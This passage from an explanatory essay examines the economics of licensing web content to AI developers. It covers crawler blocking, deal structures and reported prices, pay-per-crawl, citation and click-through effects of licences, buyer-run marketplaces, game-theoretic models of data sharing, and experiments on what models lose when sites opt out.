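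Liu cites a study by Shi, Gu and Zhu which found that 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions include a referral, compared with 31.1% of Google queries. A session can contain several questions, so the gap per question is even wider. A site that blocks ChatGPT gives up its share of a much smaller flow of visitors than a site that blocks Google. It could also, in principle, regain more readers, since many ChatGPT users get a full answer without visiting any site.

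The number of visits a site regains by blocking depends on whether the answer gets worse without its content. If 1,000 people ask ChatGPT about dehumidifiers in separate sessions, about 54 of them follow a link. If a third of those choose our review site, it gets 18 visits, and it risks losing most of these by blocking. The other 946 people will come only if ChatGPT can no longer give them a good answer, and ChatGPT can still use eleven other reviews. So the site would lose a few visits and regain almost none.

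When Google News closed, small outlets lost the most traffic because they depended on it to be discovered, while large ones had readers who came anyway. If blocking AI crawlers reduced traffic by making publishers harder to discover, small publishers should again lose the most, but Zhao and Berman found the largest losses at the biggest sites and none at small ones. This could be because ChatGPT in 2023 mostly mentioned famous publishers, so only they had mentions to lose. Something other than blocking may also have caused the fall at large sites.

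## What licences pay and whether they bring visits

Blocking AI crawlers probably wins back few readers, so many owners try to get money from AI developers instead. News Corp, which owns The Wall Street Journal, reportedly gets about $50 million a year from OpenAI. The dehumidifier reviewers would probably get at most a few dollars a month, and far more owners are like them than like News Corp.

### Forms of payment

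An owner and an AI developer can agree on several kinds of payment, and many contracts combine them. The kinds differ mainly in who loses money if the developer uses the content more or less than expected.

| Form | Usual purpose | What the owner risks | What the AI developer risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lump sum for an archive | Training | The archive proves more useful than the price suggested | The archive proves less useful |
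| Yearly access | Retrieval, often with training | Use grows but the fee doesn't, or the developer doesn't renew | Users seldom ask about anything in the content |
| Payment per use | Retrieval | AI answers seldom draw on the content | The bill grows faster than income |
| Share of revenue | Retrieval | The AI product earns little | Very little, since it pays only out of income |
| Charge per crawl | Either | One paid copy serves thousands of answers | It pays for pages it never uses |

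Early contracts mostly covered training. In July 2023 the Associated Press (AP) licensed part of its archive to OpenAI for training (Jurcys and Fenwick, 2026, *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*). The AP contract had no terms for ChatGPT's answers, but the one Axel Springer signed that December did (Fortune, 2023). Book publishers have sold training rights for individual books. HarperCollins reportedly gets $5,000 for each book and splits it equally with the author (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026, *The Economics of AI Training Data*).

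Payments for training tend not to recur. Woahn, whose company Cashmere helps publishers sell content to AI services, says a developer can reuse a good dataset for several generations of models, while every new question from a user creates demand for retrieval. Deals have moved toward retrieval. Rob Kelly, who once ran content licensing at the magazine publisher CMP Media, has logged 99 AI licensing deals. In The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026), he says that the vast majority of deals announced in 2024 included training, and that training is now the emphasis in roughly 40–50%.

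News Corp's contract with OpenAI is an example of yearly access. OpenAI's *A landmark multi-year global partnership with News Corp* (2024) announced on 22 May 2024 that OpenAI would receive current and archived articles from News Corp's newspapers, could display them in answers, and could use them "to enhance its products", a phrase broad enough to include training. A fixed fee protects News Corp if ChatGPT's users rarely ask about the news, but it also means News Corp gets no more if they ask far more often than expected. Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026), in *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*, found no sign in the public terms of this or similar contracts that payments rise with use.

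Not all of the payment is cash. News Corp's payment includes substantial credits for OpenAI's services, and Oderinwale and Kazlauskas argue that such credits tie an owner to the developer because the owner builds its systems around the developer's services. OpenAI's three-year deal with the news site Axios, from January 2025, included funding for four local newsrooms, according to Digiday.

Some newer contracts pay by use. Reach, which publishes the Mirror and the Express in Britain, signed one with Amazon in 2026 that covers Amazon's Nova model and Alexa assistant (Tobitt, 2026, *Who's suing AI and who's signing*). In October 2025, Perplexity set aside a pool of $42.5 million for publishers in its subscription product, Comet Plus. It divides the money based on how often people open a publisher's pages in its Comet browser, how often those pages appear in the browser's AI search results,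 and how often its agent uses them. The pool limits Perplexity's cost, so each publisher gets less if many join. As far as Kelly knew, ProRata, a start-up that promises publishers a share of revenue, had not yet paid its publishers by September 2026.

### Charging per crawl

Cloudflare began a private test of charging per crawl on 1 July 2025. A website's owner chooses whether to give each crawler free access, charge it or block it. If the owner charges, the server answers the crawler's request with code 402, "Payment Required", which websites had rarely used. Cloudflare collects the money and passes it on to the owner.

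The sums are small for an ordinary site. Archer, Ghili and Haghpanah (2026), in *Pay-Per-Crawl Pricing for AI*, simulated sales of 8,939 articles from HardwareLuxx, a German technology site. They assumed that an article was worth $0.004 to AI developers for each time a crawler had viewed it. They set prices using most of the articles and tested them on the other 1,729. A single price for all the test articles would have brought in $160. Their best method, which used a language model to find out what made some articles more valuable, would have brought in $264, or about 15 cents per article. The experiment can compare ways to set prices, but it can't show what developers would pay, because the researchers chose the $0.004 themselves.

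At that price, a crawler that fetched all 200 of the dehumidifier reviewers' pages every day would owe them $24 a month. The reviewers lost $42 for every 1,000 questions that AI answers dealt with, so the loss from fewer than 600 questions would exceed the month's fees. They might receive less than $24, since a developer that has to pay has a reason to stop refetching pages that haven't changed. Cloudflare says such refetching makes up more than half of the crawling by legitimate bots. If the crawler fetched each page only once, it would owe 80 cents.

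Cloudflare has moved away from this model. According to PPC Land, it argued on 1 July 2026 that crawling is a poor measure of value, since a developer might copy a page once and cite it in thousands of answers, or copy it repeatedly and never cite it. It is now testing payment based on use with two small AI search companies. Ceramic.ai pays when a publisher's content appears in its search results, and You.com lets AI agents buy a single premium item when they need it. Neither arrangement has a public price, and Cloudflare calls the effort an experiment.

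### Reported prices and the number of deals

Most prices come from press reports, because the parties keep their contracts confidential:

| Owner and buyer | Date | Reported price |
|---|---|---|
| Axel Springer and OpenAI | December 2023 | eight figures (at least 10 million) a year |
| News Corp and OpenAI | May 2024 | $250 million over five years, partly in credits |
| Dotdash Meredith (now People Inc.) and OpenAI | 2024 | about $16 million a year |
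| The New York Times and Amazon | mid-2025 | $20–25 million a year |
| News Corp and Meta | by June 2026 | up to $50 million a year |
| Mediahuis and Google | reported November 2026 | €40 million |

The Axel Springer and Dotdash Meredith figures are from Donnelly's *The Economics of an AI Future Doesn’t Work for Publishers*, the Times figure is from the Columbia Journalism Review's *Lawsuit or License?* (2025), and the Meta figure is from Tobitt. The last row is the least certain. White (2026), in the media newsletter *Pay Us for Our Content*, repeats a report by the Belgian site DaarDaar that the newspaper group Mediahuis made the deal in secret. Company accounts give a few firmer numbers. For example, Thomson Reuters has reported $33 million in AI licensing revenue, according to Price's *Mapping publisher value in the AI marketplace* (2026).

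In July 2026, Nine Entertainment, which owns The Sydney Morning Herald, licensed its newspapers to Microsoft without revealing the price. The agreement, reportedly Australia's first of this type, lets Microsoft's Copilot assistant show snippets and summaries and sends users to Nine's sites for the full story (AdNews, *Nine closes AI content deal with Microsoft*, 2026). *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's first such payment, in November, went to the AP, and that the company had until then relied on fair use while its rivals paid.

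Counts of licensing deals vary with what they include. OtterlyAI and PressRanger's *AI Licensing Deals Study* (2026) lists 91 deals between AI companies and news publishers up to 28 July 2026. Jurcys and Fenwick counted about 280 in April 2026 across all kinds of rights holder, including music and film companies. Amazon says it has more than 200 deals, while the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, could identify 13. Jia and colleagues collected 73 data deals. OpenAI was the buyer in 24 of them, and 57 had no public price.

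By every count, the owners who sell licences are mostly large. The 91 news deals cover 314 web domains, while Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues' list of reputable news sites alone had 3,369. Five media groups receive 69% of the citations that AI search services give to licensed publishers, and 88.7% of those citations go to English-language publications. OpenAI appears to sign one publisher per country, usually the largest, according to an interviewee in Reuters Institute's *When it comes to AI companies*. Kelly thinks medium-sized publishers are at a particular disadvantage, because they lack big publishers' lawyers and have less use for exposure than small ones, which mostly want people to discover them.

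Buyers may become concentrated too. An essay in ProMarket (2025) argues that if developers have to compete for licensed data, a firm that gets ahead can use its richer data to stay ahead, and newcomers will find it harder to catch up. Owners would then have fewer buyers and get lower prices.

### The fee at which selling pays

A licence pays if the fee is larger than the income it costs the owner:

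fee > extra visits lost because of the licence × revenue per visit

Suppose a newspaper site had 100 million visits a year before AI answers and earns $0.03 from each. If granting a licence makes it lose an extra 3% of those visits, that is 3 million visits, or $90,000 a year. The licence leaves it better off if the fee is more than that loss plus the cost of negotiating and running the contract.

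The owner may be tempted to use a much larger number. Suppose that AI answers are going to take 25% of the site's visits whether or not it signs, because they can draw on other newspapers. That loss is worth $750,000 a year. It feels like something the fee ought to cover, and in a negotiation the owner may well ask for it, but it doesn't belong in the decision to accept or refuse. With an offer of $500,000, the choice is:

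| | Visits | Income from visits | Fee | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the offer | 75 million | $2.25 million | none | $2.25 million |
| Accept the offer | 72 million | $2.16 million | $0.5 million | $2.66 million |

The 25% is lost in both rows, so an owner who insisted on $840,000 to cover both losses would turn down the offer and end up $410,000 poorer.

The extra loss from signing depends on how much traffic refusing would save. If the owner could cut the loss from 25% to 15% by blocking the developer, refusing would leave 85 million visits. Signing would then mean 13 million fewer visits than refusing, and the lowest acceptable fee would rise to $390,000. A newspaper with an effective paywall is closer to this case, since a licence gives the developer text it otherwise couldn't read. A free site whose pages developers already copy has much less to lose by signing.

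The value of a visit also depends on how often visitors subscribe. If one visit in 2,000 leads to a subscription worth $100 in profit, each visit brings another $0.05 on average, so the 3 million visits are worth $240,000 instead of $90,000.

The fees that large publishers get are far more than they would likely need to break even. At $0.03 a visit, $50 million a year would make up for about 1.7 billion lost visits, a quarter of all the visits CNN's site received in 2023. The number of extra visits a publisher would lose by signing is hard to estimate, and it may even gain visits if the licence brings more prominent links. In that case, signing would be profitable at any fee that covered the cost of the contract.

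### Whether AI answers cite licensed sites more

In the largest comparison, OtterlyAI and PressRanger matched 129.3 million citations from seven AI search services in June 2026 to the 314 licensed domains. On ChatGPT, news pages from publishers with an OpenAI licence averaged 10.2 citations each, 48% more than the 6.9 for pages from unlicensed news publishers. The averages include only pages with at least one citation.

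Much of this difference is unrelated to the licence, because OpenAI signed big, well-known publishers, which AI systems would probably cite often anyway. On Microsoft's Copilot, publishers that had signed with OpenAI, Amazon, Meta or Perplexity got 61–85% more citations per page than unlicensed ones, although none of those companies runs Copilot.

A better test uses publishers that signed only with OpenAI. They got 112% more citations per page than unlicensed publishers on ChatGPT and 45% more on the other services. If the 45% reflects the kind of publisher they are, they still got about 46% more citations per page on ChatGPT than that would explain (2.12 ÷ 1.45 = 1.46). The same comparison found no advantage for Google's licensees on Google, and an advantage of only six percentage points for Perplexity's licensees on Perplexity.

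This evidence suggests that an OpenAI licence raises citations, but it comes from a single month, and the two companies themselves say it shows association, not causation. OpenAI might have signed publishers whose articles already suited ChatGPT. Some of the unlicensed publishers also block OpenAI's crawlers, so part of the advantage may come from letting the crawler in, which an owner can do without a licence. Both companies also benefit if their customers think it matters which publishers AI systems cite, because OtterlyAI sells software that tracks brands in AI answers and PressRanger sells a tool for pitching stories to journalists.

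The clearest academic evidence comes from *ChatGPT as a news recommender system*, by Schatto-Eckrodt and colleagues. They collected more than 24,000 answers to questions about news in German-speaking countries over five weeks, some from ChatGPT's website and some through its API, the connection that software developers use. According to The Decoder, Axel Springer's Welt and Bild made up about 13% of the sources on the website and 2% in the API. Welt ranked first among cited sources on the website and 61st in the API.

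The same publishers appear in both halves of this comparison, so their fame alone can't explain the gap. But the website favoured prominent outlets in general. Public broadcasters' share also rose, from 12.2% in the API to 34.6% on the website, and Axel Springer's licence can't explain that. Licensed publishers may do better on the website partly because OpenAI displays them there under contract, and partly because OpenAI built the website to prefer well-known sources.

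Licences and prominence also overlap in British data. *ChatGPT’s top news sources revealed* reports that the think tank IPPR found The Guardian, which has a licence with OpenAI, in 58% of ChatGPT's answers to news questions. But IPPR's *ChatGPT draws more on GB News, Al Jazeera, and Marie Claire* (2026) also found it in 53% of answers from Google's Gemini, so the OpenAI licence explains at most a small part of its prominence in ChatGPT.

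The BBC refuses AI crawlers. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), two OpenAI models and one from Anthropic cited it in 0–0.2% of their answers, while Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, cited it in 28.5%. The researchers think xAI may crawl more permissively. Refusing crawlers can therefore affect citations far more than a licence does, at least with developers that respect the refusal.

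A licence does not seem to guarantee accurate citation. In a Tow Center test in late 2024, ChatGPT's search often misquoted or misrepresented articles from the New York Post and The Atlantic, both OpenAI partners, The Decoder reported. The test is two years old and covered an early version of the product, so it is a poor guide to accuracy today.

Among licensed publishers, 58.8% of AI citations went to best-of lists, buying guides and product reviews, and 5.1% to dated news articles. Unlicensed specialists such as NerdWallet and Healthline received more citations than almost every licensed publisher. A good review site can therefore expect AI systems to cite it without a contract. For the dehumidifier reviewers, this would help their visibility but weaken their case for a fee.

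### Whether licences bring visits

TollBit compared how often people clicked through from AI tools to sites with and without licences. Digiday's *AI licensing deals, protection measures aren’t slowing web scraping* gives the figures for 2025:

| | Earlier in 2025 | Fourth quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Sites with an AI licence | 8.8% (first quarter) | 1.33% |
| Sites without one | 0.8% (second quarter) | 0.27% |

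The gap shrank from eight percentage points to one, but at the end of the year people were still clicking through to licensed sites about five times as often. Brookings therefore overstates the change when it concludes from these numbers that the advantage of having a deal had "essentially evaporated". The comparison doesn't adjust for other differences between the sites, though. Licensed sites are mostly famous, and people may simply prefer to click on names they know. TollBit also sells licensing services, so it has an interest in the results, although a fall in clicks to licensed sites doesn't favour it.

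If the licence caused the whole of the remaining gap, a site that appears in 10 million AI answers a year would get 133,000 visits with a licence and 27,000 without. At $0.03 each, the extra 106,000 visits would be worth about $3,200, a small bonus compared with a fee of millions.

Some licensed publishers are more positive. Press Gazette reported in October 2025 that several had privately described growth in visits from ChatGPT, which OpenAI encourages by showing their stories in large feature boxes. For some publishers, visits were reaching "almost meaningful levels". This is compatible with TollBit's figures, because visits can rise while the share of people who click falls, if the number of answers grows fast enough. But the publishers' accounts include no comparison with unlicensed publishers, and ChatGPT use was growing generally, so the licences may not explain the increase. TollBit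 put AI tools' share of all referrals to publishers at 0.12% in late 2025, so even a large percentage increase would have added few readers.

### Nearly free income, or a poor substitute for readers

Kelly argues for selling because the publisher has already paid for the journalism. When he ran licensing at CMP Media, he sold a feed of a million magazine articles to companies such as LexisNexis and Bloomberg, and he describes the business as close to pure profit. He calls News Corp's OpenAI money "gravy, highly profitable". A $50 million licence that is almost all profit earns a publisher about as much as $500 million in sales at a 10% profit margin.

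Donnelly accepts that the margins are close to 100% but argues that no licence fee can make up for the revenue publishers lose when their audience goes. Readers who visit a site can sign up for a newsletter, buy a subscription or come to an event, and the publisher learns what they read. When they get the same story from a chatbot, the AI company has that relationship instead, and the publisher gets only a payment for a fixed term. News Corp's contract with OpenAI ends in 2029. If many of News Corp's readers are used to asking ChatGPT by then, the publisher will have less income of its own to fall back on when it negotiates the next contract.

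I think both arguments are right, but they apply to different decisions. Donnelly compares the fee with everything AI is taking from publishers, which is the right comparison for a publisher planning its 2030 budget. Kelly compares it with having no licence, which is the right comparison for a publisher deciding whether to accept an offer. Refusing the fee does not bring back a subscriber who has switched to a chatbot, unless the refusal leaves the chatbot unable to answer. Donnelly's concern should affect that decision only through the losses the licence itself would add, which will be larger for a newspaper that depends on subscriptions than for a free site.

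A contract can give the publisher something besides cash. Yelp's 2026 deal with OpenAI puts a request-a-quote button in ChatGPT, so a search for a plumber can become a customer lead for Yelp. Kelly thinks newspapers could similarly sell subscriptions, games and recipes inside AI answers. This would answer part of Donnelly's objection, but only if the publisher gets the customer's details as well as the sale.

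### Marketplaces run by the buyers

Publishers too small to negotiate their own contracts could sell through a marketplace, where many owners offer content on standard terms. Microsoft announced its Publisher Content Marketplace in late 2025 with the AP, USA Today Co. and People Inc. as partners. The marketplace launched with eight invited publishers, and its first buyer was Microsoft's Copilot.

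Brookings calls the publishers' position a double bind. Google's and Microsoft's AI products reduce visits to publishers' sites, which makes publishers more dependent on licensing income, and that income increasingly passes through systems the two companies control. The argument draws on more than 35 interviews and consultations with publishers, creators and licensing start-ups, according to Open Markets Institute's *Landmark New Report Warns That A Flawed AI Content Market is Accelerating*. The Institute campaigns against corporate concentration, so it was likely to be sceptical from the start, but Google's and Microsoft's conflict of interest is easy to see.

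A company that runs both a chatbot and the marketplace where the chatbot buys articles can see what rival AI developers bid and which articles they want. It also writes the rules for what counts as a use, and publishers have no independent way to check the count. Because it is also a buyer, it gains from low prices, whereas an operator that only took a commission would gain from high ones. Publishers can do badly even if the operator doesn't cheat, because a standard contract designed around the operator's own product can become the one that everybody has to accept. Brookings compares this with online advertising, where Google's illegal monopoly replaced a field of independent companies.

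Independent marketplaces avoid this conflict but have trouble finding buyers, whereas Microsoft can guarantee one. Brookings adds that most of the start-ups depend on venture capital and that a large technology company could buy them. All marketplaces also compete with free copying, since a developer has little reason to pay for a page it can scrape. Price notes that there is still no standard way to price content, and that some marketplaces charge for access and others for use.

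For now, a publisher's best protection is to sell through several channels and avoid exclusive terms. Most licences are non-exclusive, according to Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, so an owner can sell the same archive to several developers.

### Choosing buyer by buyer

The New York Times has made opposite decisions about different AI developers. It sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, after considering a deal with OpenAI. In mid-2025 it licensed its content to Amazon for a reported $20–25 million a year. In December 2025 it sued Perplexity, accusing it of copying articles word for word in its answers despite repeated demands to stop.

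These decisions make sense if the Times considered what each buyer would do with its journalism. Digiday's *Publishers rate Big Tech's AI licensing deals* observed that Amazon didn't seem to be using licensed content for AI search, so the Times could license to Amazon without appearing in a product that might draw away its readers. It would lose almost no extra visits, so nearly any fee would be worth accepting. ChatGPT and Perplexity, by contrast, answer questions about the news directly, and the Times argued in its complaint against OpenAI that such answers could remove the need to pay for a newspaper. Because the Times depends on subscriptions, its extra loss from licensing to OpenAI or Perplexity could be large, and its lowest acceptable fee would be far higher.

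The Times had made a $100 million deal with Google before any of these disputes, and Kelly thinks it sued OpenAI quickly because it already knew what its content was worth. OpenAI may have offered less, or wanted rights that the Times thought were worth more. A lawsuit could also win damages for past copying, a claim the Times would probably have to give up in a licence.

News Corp licenses content to OpenAI and Meta, while its subsidiary Dow Jones and its New York Post are suing Perplexity. In August 2026 its chief executive, Robert Thomson, threatened more lawsuits and hinted at more licences on the same occasion (Katz, 2026, *News Corp CEO Warns of ‘Slimy Sea of AI Slop’*). Everything-PR, a public relations firm that tracks these deals, counts USA Today Co., CNN and Reddit among the other owners that license to one AI company and sue another.

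An owner can also change its mind about a buyer. The Brazilian newspaper Folha de S.Paulo sued OpenAI, then settled in May 2026 by signing a commercial agreement with it. Kelly expects the Times to do the same before OpenAI goes public, on terms that let the Times sell subscriptions inside ChatGPT.

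## When the AI developer can get the same information elsewhere

An owner can choose among buyers, as The New York Times has done, only if those buyers would be worse off without its content. The dehumidifier reviewers are in a weaker position because eleven other sites have reviewed the same machines. Two models by researchers at the Technion, an Israeli university, show how other sources change an owner's decision. In one, the AI developer can buy a substitute for the owner's data, and in the other, rival owners supply the AI.

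### A competitor with another supplier

Taitler, Madmon and colleagues (2025), in *Data Sharing with a Generative AI Competitor*, study one content owner and one AI developer that compete for the same users. The owner first shares a fraction *a* of its data. The developer sees this amount, then buys an amount *x* from outside experts at a cost of *c* per unit, where *a* + *x* cannot exceed 1.

Each user wants one piece of information and goes to the owner only if the developer lacks it. The chance that the owner didn't share it is 1 − a, and the chance that the experts didn't supply it is 1 − x. The owner therefore keeps this share of users:

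(1 − a)(1 − x)

A user is worth rf to the owner and rg to the developer. The developer pays the owner a price m for each unit shared, and if m is negative, the owner pays the developer. The two incomes are:

Owner: rf(1 − a)(1 − x) + ma

Developer: rg[1 − (1 − a)(1 − x)] − cx − ma

The experts can stand for any other source of the same information, such as freelance testers, a news agency or rival websites. The cost c is then what the developer spends to use that source.

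### When nobody else has the information

Suppose that expert data costs more than a user is worth to the developer, so c is above rg. A unit of it wins the developer at most one user, so the developer buys none and x is 0. The owner's income becomes:

rf + a(m − rf)

If the price m is above rf, which is what a user is worth to the owner, the owner's income rises with the amount it shares, a, so it shares everything. If m is below rf, its income falls as it shares more, so it shares nothing. The developer's income is a(rg − m), where rg is what a user is worth to the developer, so it loses money if m is above rg. A deal that benefits both sides needs a price between rf and rg, which exists only if a user is worth more to the developer than to the owner.

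If a newspaper earns $0.08 from each reader, counting subscriptions, and the developer earns $0.02 from the same person, no price leaves both better off. If the developer earns $0.10, any price between $0.08 and $0.10 does.

Real licences probably don't require such a strict condition. In the model, every user the developer gains is one the owner loses, but a chatbot also answers people who would never have opened the newspaper. The newspaper loses no revenue from licensing its content for those people, so it can agree on a price with the developer even if a subscriber is worth far more to the newspaper than to the developer.

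### Paying to give data away

If experts cost less than a user is worth to the developer, buying x units from them adds this to the developer's income:

x[rg(1 − a) − c]

The developer buys as much as it can when the bracket is positive and nothing otherwise. The owner can therefore stop the purchases by sharing enough of its own data, and the smallest fraction that does so is:

1 − c/rg

In the example that Taitler and colleagues give, rf and rg are both 1, c is 0.32 and m is −0.1, so the owner has to pay 0.1 for every unit it shares. Sharing 68% of its data stops the purchases. These are the outcomes at that level and three others:

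| Fraction the owner shares | Bought from experts | Users the owner keeps | Owner's income | Developer's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.68 |
| 0.45 | 0.55 | 24.75% | 0.2025 | 0.6215 |
| 0.68 | 0 | 32% | 0.252 | 0.748 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 | 1.1 |

An owner that shares nothing loses every user, because the developer buys a complete substitute. An owner that shares 68% pays 0.068 to do so and keeps 32% of its users, for a payoff of 0.252. This is the highest payoff it can get while the developer still buys from experts.

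The reason is that the two sources overlap. Suppose there are 100 questions that users might ask, and each new answer the developer gets wins it a user worth 1. Expert answers are priced at 0.32 each, so a developer with no data profits from buying them. Once the owner has handed over 68 answers, a randomly chosen expert answer is new only 32% of the time. It then brings in 0.32 on average, the same as its price, so the developer stops buying and the owner keeps the other 32 users.

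Both sides gain, since the developer's income also rises, from 0.68 to 0.748. Sharing raises their combined income from 0.68 to 1, because the developer no longer spends 0.32 on experts.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The example's most surprising feature, that the owner pays the developer, comes from the negative price that Taitler and colleagues fix before the game begins. At a price of zero, the owner would still share 68%. It would earn 0.32, and the developer would earn 0.68, the same as without a deal. If the developer could set the price, it would charge the owner just under 0.28 per unit, since at 0.28 the owner does as well by sharing less and letting the experts supply the rest. The owner would then earn about 0.13 and the developer about 0.87. The owner's reason to share is therefore more robust than its reason to pay, which depends on who sets the price.

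The developer also has to accept all the data that the owner offers. The paper defends this by comparing it to output contracts, in which a buyer agrees in advance to take everything a seller produces. The assumption makes no difference in the example, because a developer would willingly accept data that it is paid to take. It matters when the price is positive. At a price of +0.1, with the other numbers unchanged, the owner would again share 68% and earn 0.388, but the developer would earn 0.612. The developer could get 0.68 from experts alone, so it would refuse the data if it were free to.

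Owners do get paid in a version of the model where the two sources overlap only partly. In one example, the overlap is 80% of the full amount, experts cost 0.6 and the price is +0.1. The owner shares half its data and earns 0.55, rather than nothing if it refuses, and the developer earns 0.45, rather than 0.40 with the experts. If the overlap were complete, the developer would earn only 0.36 from the owner's data at the same price and costs, so it would prefer the experts. An owner can therefore charge for the part of its content that the other source doesn't duplicate.

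With no overlap, the developer can order from experts exactly the answers it is missing, at 0.32 each, and it will buy all of them. The owner loses all its users whatever it does, so it should accept any fee. The developer will pay the owner up to 0.32 per unit instead of using the experts.

The cap on the developer's total data causes a different problem when substitutes are cheap. The dehumidifier reviewers have eleven rivals, so c is close to zero. If c is 0.02 and the price is zero, they would have to share 98% of their data to stop the developer from using the other reviews, and would keep 2% of their readers. In the model, they do better by sharing half their data and keeping a quarter of their readers. But that works only because each unit they share leaves the developer less room for other data. Text is cheap to store, so a real developer would take their half and read the other reviews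 in full, and the reviewers would lose all their readers.

Sharing with one developer also doesn't stop another from using the substitute. The model has only one developer, but a real owner would have to make the same arrangement with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other developers.

Even so, an open website is already close to the position in the example. It gives crawlers its pages for free and pays for the bandwidth they use, so its price is in effect slightly negative.

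### When rival owners share

Keinan and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Strategic Content Creation with GenAI*, replace the outside experts with other creators. They model a platform, such as YouTube, that hosts many creators and runs an AI that learns from the content they agree to share. The platform divides a fixed fraction of the AI's revenue among the creators who share, in proportion to the quality each contributes.

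Users divide their attention according to quality. Let q be one creator's quality, H the total quality of all the creators, and S the quality that the other creators have shared. The AI's quality is the total shared quality multiplied by α, the efficiency with which it uses data. If p is the fraction of AI revenue paid out and total traffic is worth 1, the creator's income before production costs is:

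Withholding: q / (H + αS)

Sharing: q(1 + αp) / (H + αS + αq)

Sharing adds αp to the top line, which is the creator's part of the payout. It also adds αq to the bottom line, because the AI improves and draws attention away from everyone. Comparing the two shows that the creator should share if:

p > q / (H + αS)

The right-hand side is the creator's threshold, which is higher for a large creator because its content does more to strengthen the AI that competes with it. The threshold falls as other creators share their content, because withholding from an AI that is already good does less to protect a creator.

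If three creators have quality 6, 3 and 1 and α is 1, their thresholds are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 while nobody shares. A payout of 0.45 is above the two smaller creators' thresholds, so they share. That lowers the largest creator's threshold to 6/14, or about 0.43, so it shares too.

| Who shares | Income of creator 6 | Income of creator 3 | Income of creator 1 | Kept by the platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
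| Nobody | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0 |
| Creator 1 | 0.545 | 0.273 | 0.132 | 0.050 |
| Creators 1 and 3 | 0.429 | 0.311 | 0.104 | 0.157 |
| All three | 0.435 | 0.2175 | 0.0725 | 0.275 |

Each of the three creators gains when it decides to share, but by the end all three have lost 27.5% of their income to the platform. Keinan and Ben-Porat compare this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by acting selfishly but the group does worse. The comparison is inexact because the largest creator would withhold if the others did, and it shares only after the smaller ones have made the AI good enough to hurt it.

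The incomes in the table assume that quality and total traffic stay fixed. Keinan and Ben-Porat also let creators choose their quality, and prove that when creators have identical costs, a smaller payout lowers total quality. A platform therefore has some reason to pay more than the minimum that gets everyone to share. In their simulations, platforms with strong AI did best by paying well above that minimum.

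The minimum payout shrinks as the number of creators grows. If 100 equal creators all withhold, each has a threshold of 1%, so a payout of 2% of AI revenue is enough to start the cascade. For a broad class of production costs, Keinan and Ben-Porat show that any payout above zero can sustain full sharing if there are enough creators. This result is discouraging for websites because there are millions of them.

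In the model, nobody shares when the payout is zero, yet most websites admit AI crawlers without being paid. Links and mentions probably take the place of the payout. The open sites that gained visits from Perplexity when similar publishers blocked it were rewarded this way.

The model may also overstate the power that owners have together. It assumes that the AI's quality is proportional to the total content that creators share, so an AI with access to 40% of the content is 40% as good as one with access to all of it. But a chatbot that has read four of twelve reviews of the same dehumidifiers can probably answer questions about them almost as well as one that has read all twelve.

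### What a model loses when sites opt out

The best evidence on how replaceable content is for training comes from *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025). The researchers started with FineWeb-Edu, a version of FineWeb selected for educational value, and removed every page from sites whose robots.txt blocked at least one of a list of AI crawlers in January 2025. This cut the text by 8%. They then trained otherwise identical models on the full collection, the reduced collection, and a third version that also excluded 1,158 news sites, whether or not those sites blocked AI crawlers.

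| Training text | Average score on ten general tests |
|---|---|
| Everything | 42.5 |
| Without sites that refuse AI crawlers | 42.8 |
| Also without 1,158 news sites | 42.6 |

The differences are too small to be meaningful, since scores on a single test varied by up to five points between models. Removing the news sites also did not hurt performance on questions about political claims or facts that change over time, where newspapers should help most.

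Copies on other sites are the likely reason. Fan and colleagues searched the collections for 50-word passages that matched text from The New York Times. They found a match in 0.354% of documents before removing the sites that refuse crawlers and in 0.267% afterwards. Many of the remaining matches were Times material republished on other sites, where the newspaper's robots.txt has no effect.

The refusals did make the models worse in narrower areas. The model trained without the refusing sites was worse at answering questions drawn from tables and lists and at resisting false claims written to mislead it. The loss was clearest in medicine. Fan and colleagues trained a model on 1.7 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), either leaving out refused pages throughout or adding the medical ones back near the end. Adding them back raised the score on biomedical research questions from 61.4 to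 63.0, and on public health and science questions from 44.5 to 46.9. After only 100 billion tokens, the same addition had made no consistent difference. Medical publishers therefore seem to have information that the rest of the web doesn't fully supply, though the gain was only about two points.

These models had 1.5 billion parameters, which is tiny by commercial standards, and Fan and colleagues leave open whether larger models would lose more. They might, because larger models seem to remember more of the newspaper. On questions about Times articles, existing Qwen2.5 models scored 24.4% with half a billion parameters and 36.4% with seven billion.

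However, the experiment was stricter than what most developers face, because it removed even pages that a crawler had collected years before the site refused. At least one large project has adopted the same rule. *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open language model of that name, describes applying sites' AI-crawler refusals to text collected earlier. This removed more text in English than in other languages, possibly because many large English-language publishers refuse.

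Owners of text in smaller languages may be harder to replace. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) tested how copyrighted text controlled by publishers affects Norwegian models. Adding books and newspapers tended to improve the models, while adding fiction seemed to make them worse. The open web has much less Norwegian than English text, so a Norwegian model has fewer other places to learn what the newspapers contain. The study used different data and tests from those of Fan and colleagues, so the contrast between the languages is suggestive at most.

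### How many outlets carry the same fact

To retrieve a current news fact, a developer only has to find one outlet that has it and lets its crawler in.

Mobius, Braghieri and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks*, measured how many outlets could supply each part of an answer. They collected the 7,553 web pages that a search engine retrieved for nearly 2,000 real queries about the war between the United States and Iran, all from one hour on 28 June 2026. A language model split the pages into individual facts and pieces of commentary, such as quoted reactions, and grouped those with the same meaning. An AI then answered the queries from these pieces, citing the ones it used.

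| | News facts | Commentary |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of publishers carrying a cited item | 35.1 | 5.6 |
| Cited items with only one publisher | 10.5% | 49.3% |

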